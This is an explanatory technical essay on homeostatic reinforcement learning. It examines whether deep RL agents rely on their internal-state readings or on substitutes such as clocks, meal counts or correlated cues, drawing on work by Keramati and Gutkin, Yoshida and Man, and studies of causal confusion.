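# Do deep homeostatic reinforcement-learning agents use their internal-state inputs?

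## What does a homeostatic agent sense, and what is it rewarded for?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to keep a simulated body in good condition. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each time step, an agent receives some information about its situation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. A training algorithm gradually makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Usually the programmer decides what earns reward, such as points in a game. A homeostatic agent has bodily variables, such as energy, hydration or temperature, and earns reward by bringing them closer to a target. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep body temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within narrow bounds.

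Designers normally also give the agent a reading of these variables. The trained agent may then eat because the reading is low, much as an animal eats because it is hungry, but the reward scheme alone does not guarantee this.

### Inside the agent

The *policy* is the function that turns the agent's inputs into a probability for each available action. In a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network of several layers computes the policy, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights. The network usually also produces a *value estimate*, a forecast of the total future reward in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. During training, if an action turns out better than forecast, the algorithm makes it more probable. Many of these networks also have a memory, often an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that carries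 numbers forward from one time step to the next. A policy with such a memory is *recurrent*.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the network receives what the agent senses of the outside world (the *exteroceptive input*) alongside a reading of the agent's own energy (the *interoceptive input*). A first layer mixes the two and passes the result to an LSTM. One mapping from the LSTM's output gives the action probabilities, and another gives the value estimate. The architecture doesn't treat the energy reading differently from the other inputs, so training determines how much weight it gets.

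The *internal state* is the energy level in the simulated body, and the interoceptive input is the reading of that level that the network receives. The two normally have the same value in a simulation, so they are easy to confuse. An experimenter can make them differ, as the clamps and shifts in a later section do.

### From Hull's drives to a reward

The idea behind the reward dates to 1943, when the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an animal chooses its actions to reduce its drive. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes drive as the distance between the internal state and its *set point*, the target value. According to Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), this became the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it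 later conflicted with several observations. Animals eat and drink before they are short of anything. Food injected into a vein does not reward them, although it meets the need. And a light that predicts food becomes attractive to them even though it does not reduce drive.

Engineers had tried to build on Hull before Keramati and Gutkin did. Hugues Bersini punished a simulated agent in 1994 whenever an internal variable left a safe zone, and George Konidaris and Andrew Barto built a reward out of several drives in 2006. (Later accounts of the second scheme disagree: Keramati and Gutkin take its reward to be a difference in drive, while *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* has it as a sum of drives with shifting priorities.) In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, gave a general definition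 and a proof of what it achieves. They treat the body as a point in a space with one axis per variable. The drive D is a distance from that point to the set point, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

```
r_{t+1} = k [ D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}) ]
```

Here h_t is the internal state at step t and k is a positive constant that sets the scale. D can take many forms. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) requires only that D have its minimum at the set point and rise steadily away from it.

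Combining drives with a learning algorithm resolves two of Hull's difficulties, because learning passes value back from the meal to whatever predicts it. Resolving the third requires the further assumption that the animal can estimate from taste how the food will benefit it. One of Keramati and Gutkin's examples of anticipation involves ethanol, which lowers rats' body temperature. When a distinctive cue preceded each day's injection, the temperature drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth, when the cue came without ethanol, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response. Its temperature is still at the set point when the cue appears, so it can't predict the ethanol from its temperature and has to use the cue. Even in the founding theory, then, an agent can regulate its body well using an external signal.

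### What maximising this reward amounts to

The reward pays for change. An agent that is starving and stays exactly as hungry gets zero for that step, which looks like an odd way to discourage starvation. The discounted sum shows why it works. Write D_t for D(h_t), add up the rewards, and collect the terms that contain the same D_t:

```
Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r_{t+1}
  = k [ (D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … ]
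  = k [ D_0 − (1−γ)D_1 − (1−γ)γD_2 − (1−γ)γ²D_3 − … ]
  = k [ D_0 − (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^{t−1} D_t ]
```

The agent can't change the starting drive D_0, and 1−γ is positive, so any behavior that maximizes the sum of rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. Keramati and Gutkin's claim that reward seeking and physiological stability are the same objective is based on this equivalence.

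The agent's route to the set point affects its total reward only if rewards are discounted. With γ = 1, all the drive values between the first and the last cancel out of the sum, so a policy that nearly kills the agent on the way scores the same as one that goes straight to the set point. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills in which every climb is offset by a later descent.

Their proof covers only paths that end at the set point, but simulated agents can also die. If death ends the episode at step T, the same algebra leaves a final term of −kγ^{T−1}D_T. That term exactly equals the penalty for permanent deprivation at the fatal drive level.

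Penalizing the agent by k(1−γ)D_{t+1} at every step gives the same optimum as rewarding it with the drive difference, k(D_t − D_{t+1}), because the two discounted sums differ only by kD_0, which the agent's actions can't change. The two rewards may still affect learning differently. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, took several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies, compared them on agents with continuous motor control, and found that the drive difference performed best.

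### What a meal is worth

Take one variable, energy, and let d be the deficit, the amount by which energy falls short of the set point. Let the drive be D = d², set k = 1, and let a meal restore K = 0.12 units, the meal size that Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, uses. A meal then earns

```
r = d² − (d − K)² = 2dK − K²
```

At a deficit of 0.4 this gives 0.096 − 0.0144 = 0.0816. At a deficit of 0.05 it gives 0.012 − 0.0144 = −0.0024, because the meal carries the agent past the set point to a surplus of 0.07. The break-even point is a deficit of K/2, here 0.06. Yoshida's simulated body also burns 0.05 units per step, so eating leaves the agent with a lower drive on the next step than not eating whenever the deficit exceeds 0.01. Under the formula, a double meal also earns less than two single meals at the same deficit (0.1344 against 0.1632 when d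 = 0.4). Keramati and Gutkin derive risk aversion from this curvature.

With D = |d|, by contrast, any meal that does not overshoot is worth exactly K, so the reward is 0.12 at a deficit of either 0.4 or 0.2. Hunger doesn't affect the reward until the agent is nearly full. Below a deficit of K, the reward falls off as 2d − K and turns negative at the same break-even point as before.

The choice of drive function affects how much an agent can gain from knowing its own deficit. With several needs, it also determines whether one need affects the reward for meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin choose a drive in which thirst lowers the reward for food. With a plain sum of squares, thirst doesn't affect the reward for food, because the food and water terms are added separately.

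### Two routes into the agent

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a review, describes internal-state estimates as "a primary reward signal and a control parameter". These are two separate ways for internal state to affect an agent's behavior. In the first, the simulator computes the drive before and after a step, and the training algorithm uses the difference to adjust the weights. This ends when training does, because a trained policy can run without a reward. In the second, the network receives the internal-state reading as part of its observation at every decision, both during and after training. *EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) offers a virtual environment for studying "internally driven control", a phrase that could refer to either.

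What an agent senses and what it is rewarded for are not always fully separate. For comparison, Yoshida also trained an agent that receives its latest reward as an input, so it gets some information about its body from the reward when it chooses an action.

Keramati and Gutkin found the same split in animals. Experiments that change an animal's needs after training suggest that its habits don't adjust until it relearns them. They conclude that the stored value of a habitual action may depend on the animal's internal state during learning, not during performance. Their straightforward remedy is to have the learner treat each combination of internal and external state as a separate situation, so that pressing a lever while hungry can have a different value from pressing it while full. A deep network that receives both inputs can draw this distinction, but it doesn't have to.

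Yoshida and Man ran an experiment that separates sensing a state from being rewarded for it, although the state is another agent's energy. At each step, a "Possessor" either eats food or passes it to a "Partner" that cannot act. Each agent's energy is High or Low, High drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and the episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten consecutive steps. They varied whether the Possessor's drive included the Partner's drive (at half weight) and whether the Possessor could see the Partner's energy, with 20 training runs per condition.

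| Partner's energy enters the reward | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | rarely passes food |
| no | yes | rarely passes food |
| yes | no | passes food often, whatever the Partner's state, and both survive |
| yes | yes | passes food mainly when the Partner is Low, and both survive |

In the third row, the reward depends on a variable that the policy cannot observe, but the policy still keeps it at an acceptable level by supplying more than is needed.

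In the first row, the Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy, and the agent receives that energy reading at every step. But Yoshida and Man's analysis shows that eating is the best action whether the energy is High or Low, so a network that ignored the reading would earn no less reward.

Even when information is available and useful, a policy can ignore it if something else predicted the reward just as reliably during training. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained agents to collect a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. For agent A, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the pill was on, while for agent B the two varied independently. Both agents went to the pill about 99% of the time in ordinary runs. When the experimenters moved the pill without changing the floor, agent B still followed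 it in 99.6% of cases, but agent A went to the correct side about half the time. Setting the floor type almost completely determined where agent A went, even though its reward had always depended on the pill. These agents had no simulated body, but a homeostatic agent whose energy always runs low at the same time of day is in much the same position as agent A, since it could rely on the time instead of its energy reading.

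### What counts as using the reading

Déletang and colleagues' method of setting one variable by hand and leaving the rest alone also makes the question precise. The policy is π(a | x_int, x_ext, m), where x_int is the interoceptive input, x_ext the exteroceptive input and m the memory left over from earlier steps. The test is whether changing x_int, with x_ext and m held fixed, changes the action probabilities, and whether it shifts them toward actions that meet the need. The same test applies to an agent that picks between three food sources and to a simulated quadruped that forages for two nutrients, and the answer can be yes in some situations and no in others.

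The direction matters because a policy can change with the internal-state reading in ways that don't address the need. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a proposal that a shift from fullness to hunger strengthens all of an animal's habits, including water-seeking. An agent built that way would pass the first half of the test because hunger changes its behavior, but fail the second because the change isn't specific to food.

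Yoshida's agent is a less obvious case. It chooses between three food sources, only one of which holds food at any time, and the food occasionally moves. Its only inputs are its energy and its own last action. The reward is the difference between two successive drives, so the agent can infer from a rise in energy that its last choice was rewarded. Yoshida's agents did better with the last four readings as input than with one. They probably use the reading, because they have no other way to locate the food. But using it to locate food is different from eating more when hungry. Eating at every step would soon push the energy past its upper limit, so the agent also has to rest. It could time its rests by the energy level or by how many meals it has recently found.

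In a recurrent policy, the current reading first updates the memory, and the action then depends on the updated memory. The test must therefore hold fixed the memory from before the reading arrived. The effect of a changed reading may also appear only some steps later.

The value estimate can also mislead. The expected sum of rewards contains the term kD_0, which depends on the current drive, so the interoceptive input helps the network estimate value even where the best action is the same at every energy level. In Yoshida and Man's network, the value estimate and the policy share one LSTM. If an experimenter finds the energy level represented in that layer, it may be used only to estimate value.

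## When does good regulation require reading the internal state?

A policy can ignore its interoceptive input without performing worse. If eating is always the best action, or if the agent can use a clock to time its meals, the best policy without the reading scores as well as the best policy with it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation *material* if removing it lowers the highest expected reward that any policy can reach. The paper's framework covers a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as that decision.

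If the reading is material, meaning that the best achievable score is lower without it, every optimal policy must respond to it. If it isn't material, some optimal policy ignores it, and training may find that policy or one that uses the reading. A suboptimal agent must also use the reading if it outperforms every policy that ignores it. For example, if the best policy scores 80 without the reading and 100 with it, an agent that scores 90 must be using the reading, but one that scores 70 may or may not be.

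An energy reading isn't necessarily material just because the reward depends on energy. Everitt and colleagues also give a criterion for diagrams that show which variables influence which: an observation is useless if the agent's other observations already contain everything it could reveal about the reward. An observation that this criterion doesn't rule out is material for some choice of probabilities and rewards, though not for all. A homeostatic agent's energy always affects its reward, so the criterion usually won't rule out the energy reading. Whether the reading is material then depends on how the task works.

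### Excess, competing needs and chance

If an agent has one resource and more of it is never worse, its best policy is to eat whenever it can, whatever its energy level. The same is true if its body discards any surplus above the set point, because the body then does the regulating. If excess harms the agent, it has to stop eating at some point, and its energy level determines when. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) model a foraging animal that predators catch more easily when its reserves are high, because it is less maneuverable. They note that fat reserves can't settle at a stable level without some disadvantage of this kind.

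With two needs, the agent may have to read its internal state even if excess is harmless, because drinking takes time away from eating. Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler (2025), in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, looked for the best policies for a forager with several needs, a cost of movement and resources in different places. These policies broke down into a few simple ones, each serving one need, and the forager's internal state determined which one was active. When resources were sparse, the forager stocked up on one resource before leaving for another.

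However, the forager doesn't always need to read its internal state to switch behavior in step with it. If energy and hydration fall at constant rates, and food and water stay put and never run out, the forager can repeat a fixed cycle of visits using only a clock. The cycle still has to suit the forager's body. Ciceri and colleagues found that a change in set point can abruptly change the best strategy.

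A fixed cycle works only as long as nothing unexpected happens, as experiments with Atari games show. In the original emulator, every game starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far, with occasional random changes. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning agent that responds to the screen. The Brute also outscored DQN on Space Invaders but scored lower on the other three games in the comparison. The experimenters then made the emulator repeat the previous action, instead of the chosen one, with probability 0.25. The Brute's score on Asterix fell to 308, while DQN still scored 3,123.

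Feedback can also occur below the policy, where it is easy to overlook. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) makes simulated robots walk using oscillators that receive no feedback, so the designer could compute every joint's target positions in advance. But a separate controller converts those targets into torques, and controllers of that type work by correcting the gap between a joint's target and actual positions. Similarly, a body that discards surplus energy leaves less for the policy to regulate.

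Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a limit on what a reading can add. They measure uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits. For a single step, they prove that

```
ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)
```

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without observing the system, ΔH_closed is the reduction with observation, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller has about the state X. Their example is a system that is in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, a blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty at all, but one that knows the state can always bring the system to 0. A controller with an action that forced the system to 0 from either state wouldn't need the information.

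A meal that fills the store exactly to the set point, whatever the deficit, resembles the forcing action, but a meal of fixed size only raises the energy by a constant, so an agent that doesn't know its energy stays as uncertain as before. Every failed meal then adds to the uncertainty, and only a choice that depends on the energy can reduce it again. But the inequality doesn't give a usable figure for a whole lifetime. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the many-step version is very weak because it leaves out the link between earlier measurements and the current action. The information about energy also doesn't have to come from the interoceptive input.

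### When something else reveals the state

A recurrent policy can often infer the agent's internal state from the agent's history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a *sufficient information state* as a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to control and that the agent can update from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. An LSTM's memory update has the same form. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) states a theorem that an agent with such a summary faces a fully observable problem with the summary as the state.

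In Yoshida's simulated body, the summary can be a simple count. An agent that starts with energy x₀ and has eaten n meals after t steps has energy

```
x_t = x₀ − 0.05 t + 0.12 n
```

If the agent knows its starting energy and notices each meal, it can keep a count of its energy, and reading its internal state adds no information. Yoshida and colleagues point out that people, too, can predict when they will be hungry. The count becomes inaccurate when the starting energy is random, when the body burns energy at a varying rate, or when meals differ in size. The errors then accumulate, whereas a reading is correct at every step.

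The reward can also reveal the state, as *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* notes for learners in general. With Yoshida's drive of x² and scale factor k = 100, a step spent resting earns 100[x² − (x − 0.05)²] = 10x − 0.25. An agent that receives this reward as an input can calculate its energy from it, even if its energy reading is removed.

Even an agent with no memory may be able to track time from its surroundings. If it walks around a circuit with food at one point, it eats at regular intervals and can predict its next meal from its position.

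Higginson and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which internal state stands in for memory. Their forager chooses how intensively to forage. It finds food with probability 0.7 per step of full-time foraging in good periods and 0.3 in bad ones, and each period lasts 100 steps on average. Under one strategy, the forager uses Bayes's theorem to estimate from all its past successes and failures whether food is currently plentiful. Under the other, it responds only to its current reserves. Survival over 2,000 steps differed between the two strategies by only 0.04% at the standard settings and by less than 1% at most others. Reserves rise when food is abundant and fall when it is scarce, so they reflect recent conditions. The reserve-based strategy did noticeably worse when periods lasted only about 20 steps and the food supply differed greatly between good and bad periods.

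Every strategy in this comparison, including the Bayesian one, uses reserves. The result therefore shows that a record of meals adds little to a reading of reserves, but doesn't establish that it could replace that reading. To find out which of the two a real animal uses, Higginson and colleagues propose changing its levels of appetite hormones such as ghrelin and leptin independently of its foraging success.

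### Three arms and one source of food

Yoshida tested agents in a task where energy is both the variable the agent must regulate and its main source of information about the world. The task is a *bandit*, a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs. At each step, the agent picks one of three arms or rests. One arm holds food and delivers it with probability 0.9 when picked. The food moves with probability 0.01 per step, so it stays in one place for about 100 steps on average. Energy follows the formula above, with a set point of 0, and the agent dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1. An agent that starts at the set point starves after 20 steps without food. If it knows the right arm and eats at every opportunity, it dies of surplus after about 17 steps. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, and every action except resting carries a small penalty.

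Yoshida compared four kinds of agent and averaged the results over 20 trials.

| Inputs | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| current energy | not specified | fails to survive long |
| current energy, last action | LSTM | survives longer than with energy alone |
| last four energy readings, last action | LSTM | survives longer still, and follows the food when it moves |
| current energy, last action, last reward | recurrent | quickly learns to reach 2,000 steps |

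The agent with energy alone survived only when the food happened to stay in one arm. Yoshida says this agent didn't receive its last action as an input, but doesn't say whether it kept the LSTM, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the last action.

A change in energy shows whether the agent has just been fed, because energy rises by 0.07 if it has and falls by 0.05 if it hasn't. A single reading can't show a change, so the agent needs a memory or several readings. It also needs to know its last action, because energy falls by 0.05 after a rest as well as after a failed attempt to eat, and a rise of 0.07 doesn't show which arm the food came from. An agent that chooses partly at random can't reliably reconstruct its last action from memory.

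One miss is weak evidence that the food has moved. If the food was in the agent's arm at the last step and the agent keeps trying there, the probability that the food has moved, by Bayes's theorem, is about 9% after one miss, 53% after two and 92% after three. A good forager therefore has to combine several outcomes before it switches arms.

This explains why reserves alone were nearly enough for Higginson and colleagues' forager but not for Yoshida's. Higginson and colleagues' forager only has to decide how hard to forage, and low reserves help it decide that, whereas Yoshida's has to decide where to look. In principle, a memoryless agent could use its energy level as a crude memory by trying the first arm when slightly hungry, the second when hungrier and the third when hungrier still. But if the food then moved back to the first arm, the agent would starve at the third.

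Yoshida's simplest agents may have timed their meals sensibly and still died early because they went to an empty arm for food, so their short lives don't show that they ignored their energy. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a similar problem in other simulated foragers, which got stuck in inefficient loops and survived for a much shorter time when they had no recurrent layer.

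### How long can an agent live on a schedule?

Yoshida didn't test an agent without an energy reading, so the survival time given here is this writer's own approximation. In the full task, an agent that spread its attempts at random over the three arms would gain an average of 0.12 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.036 units per step, even if it never rested. It burns 0.05 units per step, so it would starve after about 70 steps.

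Now suppose that the agent always knows which arm holds the food, so that it only has to decide when to eat. To break even on average, it must try to eat on a fraction q of steps:

```
q = 0.05 / (0.12 × 0.9) ≈ 0.463
```

That is 25 attempts in every 54 steps. If the agent spaces them evenly, the only randomness comes from the 10% of attempts that fail. Each attempt adds 0.12² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0013 to the variance of the agent's energy, or 0.0006 per step. If the agent instead attempts to eat with probability 0.463 at each step, it eats on a random 41.7% of steps, and the variance per step is 0.12² × 0.417 × 0.583 = 0.0035, nearly six times as high.

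In both cases, energy drifts up and down with no tendency to return to the set point, like a diffusing particle. *A Residence-Time Approach for Determining Position-Dependent Diffusivities from Biased Molecular Simulations* (2026) derives the average time such a particle takes to leave an interval. The expected time from any position is one short time step plus the average expected time from wherever that step leads. For a particle that starts at z₀ between the limits a and b, this gives

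```
τ(z₀) = (z₀ − a)(b − z₀) / 2D
```

where 2D is the variance added per step. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013), a review, has the same formula. Here the limits are −1 and 1 and the agent starts at 0, so the average survival time is simply 1 divided by the variance per step.

| How the agent times its meals | Attempts per step | Average survival, ignoring the cap |
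|---|---|---|
| at random | 46% | about 290 steps |
| always rests after an attempt, then tries again with probability 0.86 per step | 46% | about 1,230 steps |
| evenly spaced | 46% | about 1,670 steps |
| evenly spaced, and food never fails | 42% | no limit |
| eats whenever energy is below the set point | about 46% | practically no limit |

Only the last agent reads its energy. It starves only if food fails about twenty times almost in a row, and each failure has a probability of 0.1. With Yoshida's cap of 2,000 steps, runs on the evenly spaced schedule would average about 1,275 steps, and about 29% would reach the cap, compared with fewer than one in a thousand with random timing.

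The schedules also have to be accurate. If an agent on the evenly spaced schedule tries to eat on 47.3% of steps instead of 46.3%, it slowly accumulates a surplus, and its average survival drops from 1,670 steps to about 870. An agent that alternates between eating and resting dies of surplus after about 250 steps. Training could find the right rate, but the schedule would fail if the agent's metabolism later changed.

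If food is always available, five meals in every twelve steps supply exactly the energy the agent burns. Its energy then stays close to the set point indefinitely, even if the agent never reads its internal state.

### Inferring use from survival

For an agent with no memory, no clock and no other cue to its state, long survival in the randomized task is strong evidence that it uses its internal-state reading. If it ignored the reading, it would be equally likely to eat at every step. It couldn't space its meals, and would survive at most about 290 steps on average. If it regularly survives 2,000 steps, it must be choosing differently at different energy levels. This inference holds only if the body doesn't regulate itself and the surroundings don't act as a clock.

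Even a small addition to the inputs makes reading the internal state less necessary. In the second row of the table, the only addition is the agent's last action, which Yoshida's recurrent agents also receive. It raises the survival time of an agent without an energy reading from 290 steps to 1,230. An agent that has memory and can see whether each attempt succeeded could count its meals and reach the cap without reading its energy.

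In Yoshida's actual task, agents without a reward input need the internal-state reading to find food, but they could still time their rests by counting meals. So even their long survival doesn't show that they eat more when their energy is low.

To estimate how much survival in a given task reveals about whether agents use the internal-state reading, an experimenter can train otherwise identical agents with and without it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses this approach to study memory. It calls a task *memory-improvable* if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, and argues that only in such tasks does a better score suggest that an agent has recovered the missing information. For interoception, the agents trained without the reading would set the baseline. That baseline may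 understate what is possible without the reading, because training doesn't always find the best eating schedule. A cap on episode length can also hide a difference between the two groups. When the food supply never fails, an agent that eats on schedule and an agent that eats when hungry both reach the cap of 2,000.

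## Why might training leave a useful input unused?

Training changes a network's weights only to improve its results in the situations that come up during training. An agent that does well in those situations without its interoceptive input may never learn to use it, even if the agent will need that input later. This could happen if another cue predicts the internal state and the network learns to use that cue first, or if the interoceptive input is only a few numbers among many. It could also happen if every episode starts near the set point, or if the agent regulates itself so well that it rarely experiences a large deficit.

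No published experiment appears to have isolated any of these causes in a homeostatic agent. Experiments on other learned policies, many of them for robot arms, clearly show that a policy can rely on a correlated cue instead of the useful input. Their results conflict on whether policies leave small inputs unused, and they give only indirect evidence about starting points and narrow bands. Homeostatic agents do leave an input unused in the simpler case where it has no bearing on their reward.

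### An input that doesn't affect the reward

Yoshida and Man tested pairs of agents in three environments in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), and extended the work in a 2025 paper. The simplest environment is the food-sharing task described earlier. The Possessor could see its Partner's energy, but it rarely passed food when its reward depended only on its own energy.

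The Partner's energy doesn't affect the reward of a Possessor that always eats, even though the episode ends if the Partner stays Low for ten steps. Such a Possessor stays High, so its drive never changes and it earns zero at every step, just as it does after the episode ends. Passing food can reduce its reward, because each pass carries a 10% risk of dropping it from High to Low, which raises its drive from −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00.

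In the second environment, the Partner sits at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end. The Possessor can eat the food or carry it across. Each agent's energy falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 per meal, and the drive is the square of the energy. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field. An agent can't move if its energy drops below −0.7, and accidents occasionally push a healthy agent below that level. It then starves in about 300 steps unless the other agent feeds it.

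Agents that merely saw their partner's energy didn't learn to help in either environment. Agents reliably learned to help only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to the agent's own.

The field is less clear-cut than the food-sharing task. An agent that may later need rescuing could benefit from a healthy partner, but only if that partner has also learned to rescue. Yoshida and Man don't calculate the best policy for the field, so it's possible that training missed one that made good use of the partner's energy level.

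Yoshida and Man's 2025 paper adds an experiment that separates the input from the reward more cleanly. The Possessor now sees the Partner's energy only through an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed random network computes from that energy. A second network, the decoder, learns from the Possessor's own energy and expression how to convert an expression back into an energy level. When the Partner's drive counts toward the reward, the simulator calculates that drive from the decoder's estimate. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row environment over 20 runs, with 95% confidence margins.

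| Drives in the reward | What the Possessor sees of the Partner | Decoder trained | Decoder left random |
|---|---|---|---|
| own | expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| own | decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| own and Partner's | nothing | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| own and Partner's | expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| own and Partner's | decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

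A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats dies after about 333 steps, so the agents rewarded only for their own energy did about as well as if they had given no help. When the reward includes both drives and the Possessor sees the raw expression, training the decoder changes the reward but not the input, and survival rises from 1,125 steps to 2,625. With a trained decoder, letting the Possessor see the Partner increases survival by less, and the confidence intervals overlap with those for a Possessor that does not see the Partner.

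In the food-sharing task, ignoring the Partner's energy was the right policy, so the result isn't an example of training leaving a useful input unused. Yoshida and Man also didn't alter the input for the Partner's energy in a trained agent, so its policy may still have responded to that input in ways unrelated to helping.

### A cue that the network learns first

AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, which reports on the EVAAA benchmark, describes internal states as a "universal and valuable context" because they remain available when outside cues disappear or change their meaning. But the agent gains nothing from this advantage if the outside cues never fail during training.

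A small example shows how a cue can take over. Suppose that the right amount to eat equals the energy deficit d, and that during training a clock signal c is always a times as large as d. A network with one weight per input computes

```
amount eaten = w_d · d + w_c · c
```

After an error e, a training step changes w_d by ηed and w_c by ηec, where η is a small constant. Because c = a·d, the clock's weight grows a times as fast as the reading's. If both weights start at zero, the error disappears when

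```
w_d = 1 / (1 + a²)        w_c = a / (1 + a²)
```

With a = 3, the agent performs perfectly in training even though w_d is only 0.1. If the deficit later rises by 0.4 while the clock input stays the same, the agent eats 0.04 more when it should eat 0.4 more. If the network had already learned to time its meals by the clock before it received the energy reading, its training error would be zero from the start and w_d would never change.

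Deep networks are more complicated, but they can fail in the same way. In Déletang and colleagues' maze, for example, the agent followed the floor type instead of the pill. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe another example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Their network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking. An otherwise identical network that can't see the dashboard drives well.

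To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or failed altogether. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't. The network with past positions drove an average of 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and had about twice as many collisions.

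*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes such cases to a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the expert brake, and braking turns on the light. For a homeostatic agent, the common cause could be the passage of time, which moves the clock forward and lowers the agent's energy.

Learning from reward gives some protection against relying on a misleading cue. A car that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash, and a reward-trained network would be penalized for the crash. De Haan and colleagues use this in their solution, running policies that rely on different inputs and keeping the ones that receive the most reward. But reward can correct reliance on a misleading cue only if the cue fails during training, and the floor type in Déletang and colleagues' maze never did. A homeostatic agent would plausibly also learn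 to rely on a clock that never failed in training, but this is still a conjecture.

### A few numbers among many

The four internal variables are a small part of the input to Lee et al.'s agents, which also receive vision, smell, temperature and collision signals. In the linear example, adding inputs unrelated to the deficit doesn't change the weight that the energy reading eventually gets. Only inputs that also track the deficit reduce that weight. If nine others tracked the deficit over the same range, the energy reading would end up with a tenth of the total. Unrelated inputs could still make learning slower and noisier, and training might stop before the reading gets its full weight.

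One robot experiment fits the worry. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTR*, trained robot arms by imitation to lift boxes, pivot objects against a corner, place soft fruit in a bowl and roll dough. The network received camera images as many tokens, the units that this type of network processes, and the forces on the arm's joints as a single token. With familiar objects, policies with and without force input did about equally well in most tasks. With unfamiliar objects, the average success rates were:

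| Inputs and training | Success with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|
| camera only | 21.3% |
| camera and force | 61.2% |
| camera and force, with images blurred early in training | 87.5% |

The policies trained on blurred images had the same inputs and architecture as those in the middle row, so ordinary training had left some of the available information unused. It had still made some use of the force reading, since adding that reading raised success by 40 percentage points. The further gain from blurring may not come from force alone, because blurring may also have kept the network from memorizing how the training objects looked. Liu and colleagues didn't include a camera-only policy trained on blurred images in this comparison, so it doesn't rule out that explanation. They did find that without blurring, the network gave little attention weight to force when the arms touched the box.

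Other robot policies make the opposite error. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that receive camera images and seven numbers about the robot's gripper: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. These numbers are a form of *proprioception*, which means readings of a robot's own posture and movement. Earlier studies disagreed about whether proprioception helps. In this paper's tests, policies with both inputs did 15.8% worse than policies with vision alone.

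To find out where the problem arose, Lu and colleagues had a vision-only policy perform an assembly task, except for ten consecutive actions taken from the two-input policy. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward, but it noticeably hurt performance when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together, which is when the robot most needs its camera.

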